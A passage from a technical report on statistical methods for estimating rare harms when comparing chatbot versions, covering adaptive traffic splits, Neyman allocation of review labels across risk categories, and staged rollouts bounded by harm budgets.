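[1/π + (1/m1) × √(1/m0 + 1/m1) × log(1/δ)]³,

ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Here m1 and π are the root-mean-square outcome and Neyman share of the version that should get less traffic, m0 is the other version's root-mean-square outcome, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. In the running example, m1 is 0.01 and m0 is 0.014. Even without the logarithm, the formula gives about 2.2 billion conversations, or seven months of traffic at ten million a day. Neopane and colleagues say that the bound is tight in the worst case but can be loose for particular problems. The direct calculation above suggests that it is very loose here, since the median wait is about 950,000 conversations. Even so, that is almost the whole of the planned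 million.

The guarantee for ClipOGD-SC doesn't apply here. It requires every conversation to have an outcome of size at least c under at least one version, but almost every harmless conversation has an outcome of zero under both. So c would have to be zero, which makes the step size 1/(2c²t) infinite. Noarov and colleagues show that an adjusted rule can come within any chosen percentage of the best variance under the weaker conditions of Dai and colleagues. This removes the requirement that every conversation have a nonzero outcome, but it still treats the average squared outcome as a constant.

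Recoding the outcomes so that harmless conversations count as 1 and harmful ones as 0 would make the estimate much less precise, although the assumption would hold far better because almost no outcome would be near zero. The inverse-probability-weighted estimator would add up a million ones, each divided by a probability, and the noise from randomly assigning versions would swamp the harms. With a balanced split, its standard error would be 200 per 100,000, compared with 2.45 under the original coding.

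### Repairs and what they cost

ClipSMT gets stuck because it treats zero observed harms as a harm rate of zero. Smoothing is a simple fix. If the developer adds half a harm to each version's count, the first harm by the new version raises its share to 63% instead of 98%, and the baseline keeps enough traffic to produce a harm of its own fairly soon. *On Response-Adaptive Targeting Strategies for Multi-Treatment Experiments* reports simulations of three treatments in which rules that moved aggressively toward their target share fluctuated more in small samples than gentler ones.

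Using prior estimates smooths the allocation more strongly. The developer could start both versions with the baseline's known record, say 10 harms in 100,000 earlier conversations. The first new harm then moves the share only to 51%, and after a million conversations it is still about 58%. However, the rule also responds more slowly when the new version is very different. If the new version were ten times as harmful as the baseline, its best share would be 76%, but after 100,000 conversations the rule would have reached only 67%. Old data can also skew the allocation if the harm rate has changed since the developer collected it.

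A developer can instead keep the split even until it has observed enough harms, which trial statisticians call a burn-in. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) finds that a longer burn-in makes the allocation less likely to move in the wrong direction but reduces the gain in power. In the running example, a 99% chance of at least one baseline harm requires a burn-in of about 92,000 conversations, nearly a fifth of the balanced experiment.

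Updating in batches has a similar effect and suits live services better. The formal rules assume that each outcome is known before the next assignment. A service with ten million conversations a day handles about 7,000 a minute, so even a one-minute delay in the verdicts breaks this assumption. *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments* (2026) studies a rule that sets each batch's traffic shares by applying the Neyman formula to the previous batch. The rule's excess variance in each batch is at most proportional to the squared error of the previous batch's estimates, so batches must be large enough to contain a useful number of harms. A batch of 1,000 conversations would contain no baseline harm 95% of the time, while a batch of 100,000 would contain about five. Large batches delay the response to a dangerous version, so the developer needs a separate, faster check for stopping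 the experiment.

The most dependable fix is a hard cap on each version's share of traffic, such as keeping the new version between 35% and 65%. ClipSMT can then still get stuck at 65%, but the baseline takes only about 29,000 conversations on average to show a harm, instead of 2.1 million. In the long run, the cap raises the variance only if one version is more than 3.4 times as harmful as the other. At a ratio of 10, the variance is about 5% higher than with the best split, but a difference that large is easy to detect anyway.

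Changing the measured outcome can stop a rule from sending more traffic to the more harmful version, which a cap does not do. *Safety-Driven Response Adaptive Randomisation* (2025) proposes a cancer trial that measures how long patients tolerate a treatment before doctors have to reduce the dose. If these times follow an exponential distribution, the treatment with the longer average time also has the larger standard deviation, so Neyman allocation assigns more patients to the better-tolerated treatment. A chatbot developer could similarly measure the time until a user's first harm, but nearly all users would finish the experiment without one.

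An upper cap alone can make ClipSMT worse. If the developer limits the new version to 10% of traffic, the baseline causes the first harm 82% of the time because it handles nine times as many conversations. The rule would then cut the new version's share from 10% to about 2%, since no harm has been recorded for it, and half the time the share would stay that low for another 350,000 conversations or more. A fixed 10% share avoids this problem.

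## Applying the same rule to risk categories and labelling effort

The Neyman allocation saves little when splitting traffic between two versions with similar harm rates, but it can save most of the work of examining their conversations. The running example has assumed so far that every conversation gets a verdict. In practice, a trustworthy verdict, or label, may need a clinician or an expensive language model, so the developer can afford only a limited number. The savings can be larger here because harm rates can differ by a factor of hundreds between kinds of conversation. Examining a finished conversation also exposes nobody to further harm.

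### Where harms concentrate

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found moderate or severe signs in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

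Narrower harms can be far more concentrated. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Williams and colleagues found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If nearly all of those unsafe replies answered messages with such signs, about 7% of replies to those messages would be unsafe, and almost no other replies would be. The 7% is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different months and models.

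A test of the companion chatbot Replika also found that harm depended heavily on what the user had just said. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), 65.8% of the harmful replies followed messages expressing an intention to do something risky. The users were AI personas, so the test doesn't show how often real people send such messages.

### Dividing labels among categories

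Suppose category h contains a fraction W_h of all conversations, and its outcomes have standard deviation σ_h. To estimate the overall harm rate, the developer labels n_h randomly chosen conversations in each category, multiplies each category's observed harm rate by W_h, and adds the results. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W_h²σ_h²/n_h over the categories.

As with the cost-weighted rule, the variance is lowest when one more label would reduce it by the same amount, about W_h²σ_h²/n_h², in every category. This means

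n_h is proportional to W_h × σ_h.

This is Neyman's original survey rule. When harms are rare, σ_h is close to the square root of the category's harm rate. If the category contains a fraction H_h of all harms, its labels should therefore be proportional to √(W_h × H_h), and

variance relative to a random sample = (sum of √(W_h × H_h))².

Suppose that 2% of the baseline's conversations contain 80% of its harms, with the overall rate still at 10 per 100,000. The harm rate is 400 per 100,000 in this high-risk category and about 2 per 100,000 elsewhere. The formula gives √(0.02 × 0.8) = 0.126 for the high-risk category and √(0.98 × 0.2) = 0.443 for the rest. The high-risk category should therefore get 22% of the labels, which reduces the variance to 0.32 of its value under random sampling.

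| Share of labels in the high-risk category | Variance relative to a random sample | Expected harms found with 100,000 labels | Of these, in low-risk conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (proportional to size) | 1.00 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 22% (Neyman allocation) | 0.32 | 90 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 201 | 1.0 |
| 80% (proportional to harms) | 1.00 | 320 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1.98 | 360 | 0.2 |

Putting 90% of the labels in the high-risk category would work well for a developer looking for examples of harm, but it would make the estimated harm rate twice as noisy as random sampling would. This is because the low-risk conversations still contain a fifth of all harms, and too few of them would be labelled to measure those harms well.

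The Neyman allocation has the same weakness to a lesser degree. With 100,000 labels, about one sample in five would contain no low-risk harm. In those samples, the estimate would leave out a fifth of the true harm rate, and the usual standard error would be too small.

Wrong guesses about the categories raise the variance relatively little, because 78% of the labels still go to low-risk conversations. If the supposedly high-risk category turned out to be no more harmful than the rest, the variance would be 24% higher than with random sampling. If the new version doubled the overall harm rate and all the extra harms were in the low-risk conversations, the same allocation would still lower the variance of its estimated rate by 21%.

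When comparing two versions, the developer can divide the labels among four groups, one for each combination of version and category. If harms are equally concentrated under both versions, the variance is 69% lower than with an equal number of random labels for each version. Only about one percentage point of this reduction comes from giving the two versions different numbers of labels.

### Why labels cannot replace exposure

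These savings depend on the developer having plenty of conversations to choose from. Giving 22% of the labels to a category that contains 2% of conversations means sampling it at 11 times the rate of a random sample, and a short experiment may not contain enough high-risk conversations for this. If there are too few, the developer should label all of them and use the remaining labels for low-risk conversations.

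The next table assumes a million conversations split evenly between the versions. Standard errors are for the harm-rate difference, per 100,000.

| Share of low-risk conversations labelled, with all high-risk ones | Total labels | Standard error | Standard error with the same number of random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 510,000 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 216,000 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
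| 10% | 118,000 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

With 118,000 well-chosen labels, the true difference of 10 is still about 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with only 1.4 for the same number of labels chosen at random.

However, labelling only some conversations cannot make the estimate more precise than labelling all of them. The balanced experiment that detects a doubling needs 514,000 conversations, all labelled. The developer could match its precision with about 167,000 labels, but would need 1.85 million conversations to find enough high-risk ones, which would raise the expected excess harms from 26 to 93. Selective labelling therefore suits the baseline best, since its conversations take place anyway. For the new version, the developer should first decide how much exposure is acceptable and then label the resulting conversations.

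### Scoring everything and reviewing a sample

The categories can also be based on classifier scores instead of topics. In a two-phase design, a cheap classifier scores every conversation, and reviewers then examine a random sample that favours conversations with high scores. The analyst divides each reviewed outcome by its chance of selection, so the classifier's mistakes make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. If the classifier flags 1% of conversations and these contain 90% of the harms, the rule gives them 23% of the labels, which reduces the variance by 83% compared with simple random sampling.

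Every conversation must have some chance of review. Sharma and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to filter out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to classify the rest. In validation, the filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problems under study. The larger model never saw the conversations the filter removed, so the design would miss the rest. When comparing versions, the filter may miss a different share of harms for each. If it missed 10% of the baseline's harms and 30% of the new version's, a true ratio of 2 between the new version's harm rate and the baseline's would be measured as 1.56. Reviewing a random sample of the filtered-out conversations would correct this bias.

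Scores used only to choose conversations for review can depend on the model's replies. But if the developer wants to compare the versions within a category, it should define the category from information available before either version replies. Otherwise, a version that steers users towards distressing topics would change which conversations the category contains.

Human reviewers also tend to miss rare cases. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this tendency on a medical crowdsourcing platform. A fifth of the cases were truly positive. Workers got feedback on cases with known answers, and the experimenters varied the share of positives among those cases. They recommend adjusting that share, asking workers for probabilities instead of yes/no answers, and recalibrating the results. The problem could be worse for chatbot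 harms, because even under the Neyman allocation only about 1 in 1,100 reviewed conversations is harmful. Reviewers should see both versions and both categories in one mixed queue, without knowing which is which, so that they don't miss more harms in one group than in another.

### Sampling by the square root of risk

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, extend two-phase sampling by using a model's predictions in the estimate as well as in the choice of labels. Let f(X) be the predicted outcome for a conversation X, Y the true outcome, and π(X) the probability of obtaining a label. Each conversation contributes

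f(X) + (Y − f(X))/π(X) if it has a label, and f(X) if it does not.

The average of these contributions is unbiased even when the predictions are poor. If every conversation has the same chance of a label, the method reduces to prediction-powered inference, an earlier technique that uses predictions only in the estimate.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three data sets. The table shows how many fewer labels it needed for confidence intervals of the same width.

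| Estimate | Saving over random labels without predictions | Saving over prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | Over 75% | 20–25% |

Predictions alone would help much less with rare harms. If a classifier can only place conversations in the two categories above, prediction-powered inference lowers the variance by 0.3%. Even in the high-risk category, 249 of 250 conversations are harmless, so the category is a weak predictor of whether any one conversation is harmful. Nearly all the benefit has to come from choosing which conversations to label.

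Zrnic and Candès prove that the best labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. For a yes/no outcome with an accurately predicted probability p, this is √(p(1 − p)), which is the Neyman allocation with each conversation as its own category. In practice, they use the simpler measure 2 × min(p, 1 − p) for these outcomes. When harms are rare, this equals 2p, so a conversation with 100 times the risk is 100 times as likely to get a label, whereas the best rule would make it only about 10 times as likely.

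In the running example, the simpler measure puts 80% of the labels in the high-risk category, and the earlier table shows that this is no better than random sampling. But Zrnic and Candès also recommend mixing their rule with uniform sampling. An equal mix, their default when labels arrive one at a time, puts 41% of the labels in the high-risk category and lowers the variance by 63%.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this weakness by learning from data how labelling probability should depend on uncertainty. The method, OPAL, can also directly minimise the variance of a comparison between two groups. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays to compare how common an enlarged heart was among patients above and below 40. Their estimate was as precise as one made without predictions from nearly three times as many randomly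 chosen labels.

### Evidence from model evaluation

The published test closest to rare harms is from Amazon. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) estimated the error rate of a classifier that was wrong in 0.44% of 342,035 cases. With 500 labels, random sampling had 2.6 times the mean squared error of proportional sampling by category, 4.2 times that of sampling by score, and 6.3 times that of a combination of the two. The sampling probabilities in this test were based on the square roots of the scores, as the theory for rare harms suggests, although other exponents did well on other data sets. An error rate of 0.44% is still 44 times the baseline's harm rate in the running example.

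Marsigli and Lopez de Haro did not use the Neyman allocation between categories because they consider it generally infeasible when the variances are unknown. A chatbot developer that has already labelled some of the baseline's traffic can estimate these variances, since a yes/no outcome's variance follows from its rate. The new version may have a different pattern of harms, but the earlier calculations suggest that the allocation still works well with fairly large errors in the estimates.

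In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model answers benchmark questions correctly. They had a weaker model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and allocated labels with an approximate Neyman rule. On average, this needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. Their rule adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation so that no group gets too few labels. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is at most 0.5, so this offset keeps the allocation close to proportional to group size. In the running example, it would give the high-risk category 2.2% of the labels instead of 22%, which would remove nearly all the benefit.

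*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares several methods on human preferences between chatbot replies and on 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence. It recommends starting by grouping items by automatic score and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in the main tests. Allocations learned from a pilot, but kept close to those based on scores alone, helped for 17 of the 19 systems but in only one of eight tests on preferences. After such pilots, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

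Their advice would not carry over to rare harms, because the outcomes they studied are common. When rates range from 20% to 80%, standard deviations range only from 0.4 to 0.5, so proportional sampling is nearly optimal. In the running example, proportional sampling by category gains only 0.3% over random sampling, and almost all of the benefit comes from unequal allocation. They also found that unequal allocation increased error when scores were confident but human verdicts varied, and this warning does apply to rare harms. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) likewise warns that poor uncertainty scores can make active labelling very noisy. Keeping a large share of labels for conversations that look safe limits the added error.

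### Separate traffic shares for each group

Categories can also guide the traffic split. Noarov and colleagues designed an adaptive rule called MGATE (Multi-Group Average Treatment Effect) to find a good split within every group at once. A conversation may belong to several groups, such as health questions and new users.

Each group runs its own copy of ClipOGD-SC, the rule whose steps shrink over time. When a conversation arrives, MGATE averages the traffic shares from the conversation's groups and uses the result as the probability for randomly assigning a model version. Once the outcome is known, it updates those groups' shares and gives more weight to groups whose shares would have produced a lower variance than the average.

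Noarov and colleagues prove that the Neyman regret within every group grows no faster than about √T times the square root of the number of groups. T counts all conversations, including those outside the group, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. If harms under both versions are concentrated as in the running example, a balanced split has a Neyman regret of about 14 in the high-risk category over a million conversations. With two groups, the guaranteed limit is above 1,400, even with a constant of 1. The proof also relies on ClipOGD-SC's requirement about nonzero outcomes, although Noarov and colleagues note that using Clip-OGD's updates instead would relax it.

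In the test on microfinance data, MGATE had lower regret in every group than the two rules that ignore groups. But the researchers built the groups from a score that uses both of each client's potential outcomes, and a real experiment would reveal only one. They acknowledge this and describe the groups as illustrative. The test therefore shows what MGATE can do with nearly ideal information. Categories such as conversation topic would usually be less informative.

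MGATE would help little in the running example, even with perfect information. If the new version doubles the harm rate in every category, its best share of traffic is 59% in all of them. If it quadrupled the rate in one category, the best split there would lower the variance by only about 10% compared with an even split.

### Withholding the new version from high-risk conversations

A developer could keep the new version away from high-risk conversations. OpenAI already does something similar in ordinary service by rerouting sensitive conversations from the model they began with to a safer one. In a balanced experiment with a million conversations, withholding the new version from the high-risk category would lower expected excess harms from 50 to 10.

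But the experiment would then measure only the safer conversations, where the harm rates are about 2 and 4 per 100,000. Detecting a doubling there takes about 2.5 million conversations instead of 514,000. Expected excess harms return to 26 because detecting a doubling requires about the same number of harms wherever they occur. An experiment confined to high-risk conversations would also cause about 26 excess harms, but would need only about 12,800 conversations.

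Results from safer conversations may also be weak evidence about riskier ones. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about self-harm and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A comparison that left out these conversations would have missed the improvement, and could also miss a deterioration.

A middle course is to give the new version a smaller share of high-risk conversations. If every excess harm counts equally and the new version's overall share is low, the cost-weighted rule gives it the same share in every category, because high-risk conversations have a higher variance, which raises the share, and a higher expected harm, which lowers it by the same factor. A smaller share makes sense when harms in the high-risk category are more serious. If each of them counts 25 times as much as a harm elsewhere, and the developer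 still wants to estimate the unweighted difference in harm rates, the new version's share of high-risk conversations should be about a fifth of its share in other categories.

The developer also has to decide what happens when an ordinary conversation becomes high-risk partway through. Moving it to the baseline protects the user, but any harm this prevents makes the new version look safer than it would be without rerouting. If the service will keep rerouting such conversations after release, the comparison measures the new version as people will use it. If rerouting will stop at release, the developer can replay those conversations with the new version and review its replies without showing them to users.

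## Raising the new version's traffic in stages

A developer can limit harm by keeping the new version away from high-risk conversations. It can also restrict the new version's traffic at first and allow more as evidence of safety comes in, which software companies call a staged or phased release. The developer sets each new limit based on the results so far.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and safeguards based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

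### LinkedIn's test before each increase

LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year by 2018, and a typical one took almost a month to reach all users. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that staff used over 300 different sequences of traffic shares in 2015, and waited about as long at 5% as at 50%. Slow releases were not always safer, because a feature that cuts revenue by 1% loses more money in two weeks at 10% of traffic than in two days at 50%. In their example, only the test at 50% is large enough to detect the loss.

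Their framework, named after speed, quality and risk, first raises the share as fast as the risk allows. It then holds the share at 50% for at least a week to measure the effect. Two optional phases follow, one to check that the servers can cope and one that keeps a few users on the old version for a long-term comparison. In the first phase, the risk of moving to a traffic share q is

R(q) = |δ| × r × q,

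where δ is the relative change in a metric and r is the fraction of traffic that the feature affects. Xu and colleagues also set minimum values for r and q, so that a very bad feature counts as risky even at a tiny share.

A new chatbot model affects every conversation it handles, so r is 1. If it doubles the harm rate and gets 1% of the traffic, R is 1%, meaning the service's total harms rise by 1%. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that is ten excess harms a day.

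Each day, an algorithm tests whether the risk at 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of traffic would exceed a tolerance set by the owner of the metric. It moves to the largest share that passes. If every share fails, it stops the increase, and if the evidence is unclear, it waits. After seven days without a decision, it recommends raising the share anyway. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of wrongly raising the share but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding it back, because it had other systems for catching bad features quickly. A developer worried about serious harm would probably want to swap those two figures.

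Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments. With one day of data at a 5% share, it cleared 58% of them, and it would still have cleared all of these after a week. This agreement is partly due to the algorithm's design, since it clears undecided experiments by default on day seven. In a replay of the whole first phase, 71% of experiments reached a 50% share, in about half the time they had originally taken. The replay measured speed and consistency, but not how often the algorithm would have cleared a harmful feature.

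The seven-day default is the main weakness when harms are rare. A smaller service with 100,000 conversations a day might give the new version 1% of traffic and tolerate a 1% rise in total harms. In a week, the new version would handle 7,000 conversations and, if it were twice as harmful as the baseline, cause 1.4 harms on average. With equal prior odds, the test would block a move to 5% only after seven harms by the end of the week. It would therefore almost always stay undecided, and the developer would raise the share of a version that breaches the tolerance.

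The tolerance also applies to each day separately, so a version that causes slightly less harm than the daily limit can keep doing so throughout the release.

### A limit on the total loss

Engineers at Uber limited the total instead. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, choose a tolerable loss C and a risk R, and require that

Pr(total loss exceeds C, given the data) ≤ R.

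The total loss is the number of people who have used the new feature, including those in the next stage, multiplied by the average loss per person. Nobody knows that average exactly, so the method starts from a prior (a probability distribution for the unknown effect before any data) and updates it after each stage. If u is a loss per person that the updated distribution puts only a probability R on exceeding, the rule allows

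next stage = C/u − people exposed so far.

Good results lower u, which makes the next stage larger. If the result is negative, nobody new gets the feature. The rule can raise the share to at most 50%, and a separate statistical power calculation determines whether everyone gets the feature. Another algorithm monitors the results throughout and can trigger a withdrawal.

Zhao and colleagues compared this rule with two fixed daily schedules, using 200 simulated releases per setting. Some simulations used artificial data, and others used records from a real Uber release, to which they added an artificial deterioration averaging 5%. On the real records, the risk rule detected the deterioration after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 hours for the slower schedule (1%, 5%, 20%, then 50%). It also released harmless features sooner, after 52 hours instead of 67.

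The rule kept the risk close to its 10% target. Losses exceeded C in about 10% of the artificial releases and 12% of those based on real records, a gap that chance could explain with 200 repetitions. In the releases based on real records, losses also exceeded C 12% of the time under the slower schedule, and 22% of the time under the faster one, which went to 10% of traffic on the second day. In this test, the rule was therefore faster than the slower schedule at the same risk. The metric was a yes/no outcome that occurred 70% of the time, so each stage provided plenty of information.

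### The same rule with a budget of 20 harms

Suppose the developer in the running example sets a harm budget of 20 excess harms and accepts a 5% risk of exceeding it. The developer knows from ordinary traffic that the baseline causes 10 harms per 100,000 conversations. The new version handles 10,000 conversations in the first stage and causes no harm.

The harm rate can be above zero even when no harms have been observed, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the rate is p1, the chance of no harm in n conversations is about exp(−n × p1), which falls to 5% when n × p1 is 3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/n, or 30 per 100,000 here. A Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives the same limit.

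At that limit, the new version would cause 20 more harms per 100,000 conversations than the baseline, so the budget of 20 covers 100,000 conversations.

Whether all of these can come in the second stage depends on how the developer counts harm from the first. Zhao and colleagues assume the same pessimistic harm rate for past conversations as for future ones, which leaves 90,000 conversations. The developer could instead count the harms that actually occurred. The baseline would have caused one harm on average in the first 10,000 conversations and the new version caused none, so the budget would rise to 21 and allow about 105,000 more. The example below uses the stricter method.

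The second stage brings the new version's total to 100,000 conversations. The table shows how the third stage depends on the harms so far.

| Harms in 100,000 conversations | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 | Total conversations the budget allows | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.2 | No limit | No limit |
| 9 (expected if the new version matches the baseline) | 15.7 | 351,000 | 251,000 |
| 18 (expected if it is twice as harmful) | 26.7 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
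| 21 | 30.2 | 99,000 | None |

The "expected" counts assume that the first stage had no harms, as in the example. With four harms, the upper limit is below the baseline's rate, so the budget no longer restricts the release.

The rule slows the rollout of a version with a doubled harm rate even if the developer hasn't established that the rate has doubled. As evidence builds up, the estimated excess approaches the true 10 per 100,000 and the total allowed approaches 200,000 conversations, which would use up the budget exactly. If the developer instead set a new budget of 20 at each stage, 18 harms would permit another 120,000 conversations. The expected excess harms would then reach 22 by the end of the third stage, and further stages would add more.

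If the first stage of 10,000 conversations produces no harms, that is weak evidence against the new version being twice as harmful as the baseline. This result would occur 37% of the time if the new version matched the baseline and 14% of the time if it were twice as harmful. It is strong evidence against a tenfold increase in harm, under which it would occur only about once in 22,000 trials. Even a single harm in the first stage would cut the second stage from 90,000 conversations to 43,000.

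The budget limits the number of conversations, so the new version's share of traffic determines only how quickly it uses them up. At ten million conversations a day, the second stage takes 22 hours at a 1% share and about two hours at 10%. If verdicts arrive late, the developer has to count conversations that don't yet have a verdict as exposure, but not as evidence of safety.

These calculations use exact limits for small counts, whereas Uber's formula assumes that averages follow a normal distribution. Suppose the comparison group also has 10,000 conversations, one of them harmful. With a flat prior, Uber's formula would put the upper limit on the excess at only 6.4 per 100,000 and allow about 300,000 more conversations instead of 90,000. If the comparison group had no harm either, the estimated variance would be zero and the formula would set no limit. A developer who adopts the rule for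 rare harms should therefore replace the normal distribution with one for counts.

### Dividing the risk among stages

A 5% risk at every stage can add up to more than 5%. Over three stages, it could reach 14%, because a release that stays within budget in one stage faces a new risk in the next. Li, Mao and Bojinov, in *Balance Risk and Reward*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, divide one overall risk among the stages. They prove that the chance of ever exceeding the budget stays below δ if the stage risks Δ1, Δ2 and so on satisfy

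1 − (1 − Δ1)(1 − Δ2)…(1 − ΔT) ≤ δ.

Dividing an overall risk of 5% equally allows 1.7% per stage for three stages and 0.5% for ten. In the running example, planning for three stages would lower the total number of conversations allowed after a harmless first stage from 100,000 to 65,000. Planning for ten would lower it to 47,000.

Li and colleagues describe the problem as a batched bandit, in which the algorithm sets the traffic share for one group of users at a time. What they call cost corresponds to excess harms, which are the harms to users given the new version beyond those they would have had under the old one. Nobody observes how these users would have fared under the old version, so the algorithm estimates this from the comparison group.

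Before each stage, the method updates its estimates of both versions and predicts the total loss for every possible stage size. It then picks the largest stage, up to half the available users, that keeps the chance of exceeding the total loss limit within that stage's allowance. Finding this size only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no size meets the allowance, no new users get the feature.

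The prediction includes the randomness of individual outcomes, which Uber's rule leaves out. Assuming that harms under the two versions are independent, if the new version handles another 100,000 conversations after the harmless first stage, the chance of more than 20 excess harms in them is about 5.4% with this randomness included and 5% without it.

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases in each of five settings, with ten stages of 500 users per release. They allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. In the four settings where the feature's effect was constant, between 1.2% and 1.5% of releases exceeded it, even when outcomes were yes/no or had extreme values. In the fifth, the feature became worse at every stage, and 18% of releases exceeded the budget.

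That failure could well occur with chatbots. The algorithm assumes that the next stage will resemble earlier ones, but a harm such as emotional reliance may take weeks to build up. The early stages would then look safe, and the algorithm would expose many more people before the harm appeared. A minimum waiting time between stages would help but would slow the rollout. The yes/no outcomes in the simulations were common, at 42% and 58%, as in Uber's test, so the simulations do not show how well the method works for rare harms.

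The same paper reports a test of the method on a six-stage LinkedIn release, though privacy rules forced the researchers to simulate individual users from group averages. LinkedIn's staff had chosen their schedule by judgement, and it roughly matched the one the algorithm produces when it reserves part of the budget for later stages. Thall and Wathen's bandit procedure, which Korn and Freidlin had tested for clinical trials, did poorly by comparison. Depending on one setting, it raised traffic too fast at the start or too slowly afterwards, and in a separate simulation it exceeded the budget.

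### How the prior decides the first stages

No harms have been counted before the first stage, so the developer must choose the size of that stage entirely from prior beliefs. A stage of 10,000 conversations can use up a budget of 20 only if the new version's harm rate is at least 210 per 100,000, or 21 times the baseline's. The developer must be 95% sure that the rate is below that. Replay forecasts usually justify this confidence, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of about 21.

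The next table applies the budget rule to three priors. Each has the strength of a certain amount of earlier evidence.

| Mean of the prior, per 100,000 | Strength, in conversations | First stage allowed | Excess harms in that stage if the new version is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 6,900 | 6 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 36 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 351,000 | 316 |

The last row is for a developer who assumes that the new version is like the old one and treats 100,000 of the baseline's conversations as evidence about the new version. This prior stabilises an adaptive traffic split, as the earlier discussion of smoothing showed, but using it to set an exposure limit is dangerous.

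The optimistic prior also weakens the response to early harms. Suppose the developer still begins with only 10,000 conversations, and the new version causes ten harms, ten times as many as the baseline would cause. With a flat prior, the rule would allow only about 2,500 more conversations. With the optimistic prior, it would allow 120,000, which would cause about 108 excess harms if the true rate is ten times the baseline's.

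A prior can also be too optimistic even when its mean is correct. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, studied an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, using a prior with exactly that mean. After 100 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 10% of the time. The prior was weak, equivalent to ten observations, and a weak prior with a mean near zero puts most of its probability far below that mean.

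In the running example, a developer might choose a prior with a mean of 20 per 100,000 and a strength of only 1,000 conversations, thinking that it assumes a doubling of the harm rate and carries little weight. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be 9.4 per 100,000. This is below the baseline's rate, so the budget would no longer restrict the release. With a flat prior, the budget would still allow only 90,000 more conversations. Xue and colleagues recommend choosing the prior that puts the highest density on the expected rate, which gave much better intervals in their tests.

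Zhao and colleagues chose a pessimistic prior, which assumed that the feature moved the metric in the harmful direction. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) take another approach for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They ask the assessor only for a defensible belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Their method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief and calculates how much further the cars can run at an acceptable risk.

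In the running example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the new version is no more harmful than the baseline. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the developer could raise the total to about 268,000, even under the least favourable prior. With only 50% confidence, the total is 68,000. The developer no longer has to choose an arbitrary shape for the prior, but the answer still depends heavily on their initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues show how much evidence such confidence can replace. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than the average driver needs only 69 million.

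### Why these methods aim for speed

All three methods try to reach a 50% share quickly, within a limit on risk. Their designers wanted to release good features sooner, and Xu and colleagues tell experimenters not to wait for statistical significance at small shares. The methods aim for 50% partly for precision. Xu and colleagues choose it because it normally gives the smallest variance, and Li and colleagues describe it as the stage with the most statistical power. All three choose the smaller, earlier shares based on risk and speed, not variance. This makes little difference while the share is capped at a low level, because the most precise share allowed is usually the cap itself, which leaves nothing to adapt. Raising the cap faster then improves both precision and speed.

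Zhao and colleagues suggest making the budget C large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters. In the running example, an experiment with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the harm rate causes about 26 excess harms if traffic is split evenly, and 18 if the new version gets 10% of it. A budget of 20 is therefore enough for the second design but not for the first.

A precision target can also limit the size of a stage. Another of Uber's ramp-up methods calculates how many people the experiment needs for the desired power and exposes no more than that. Combining this with the harm budget gives

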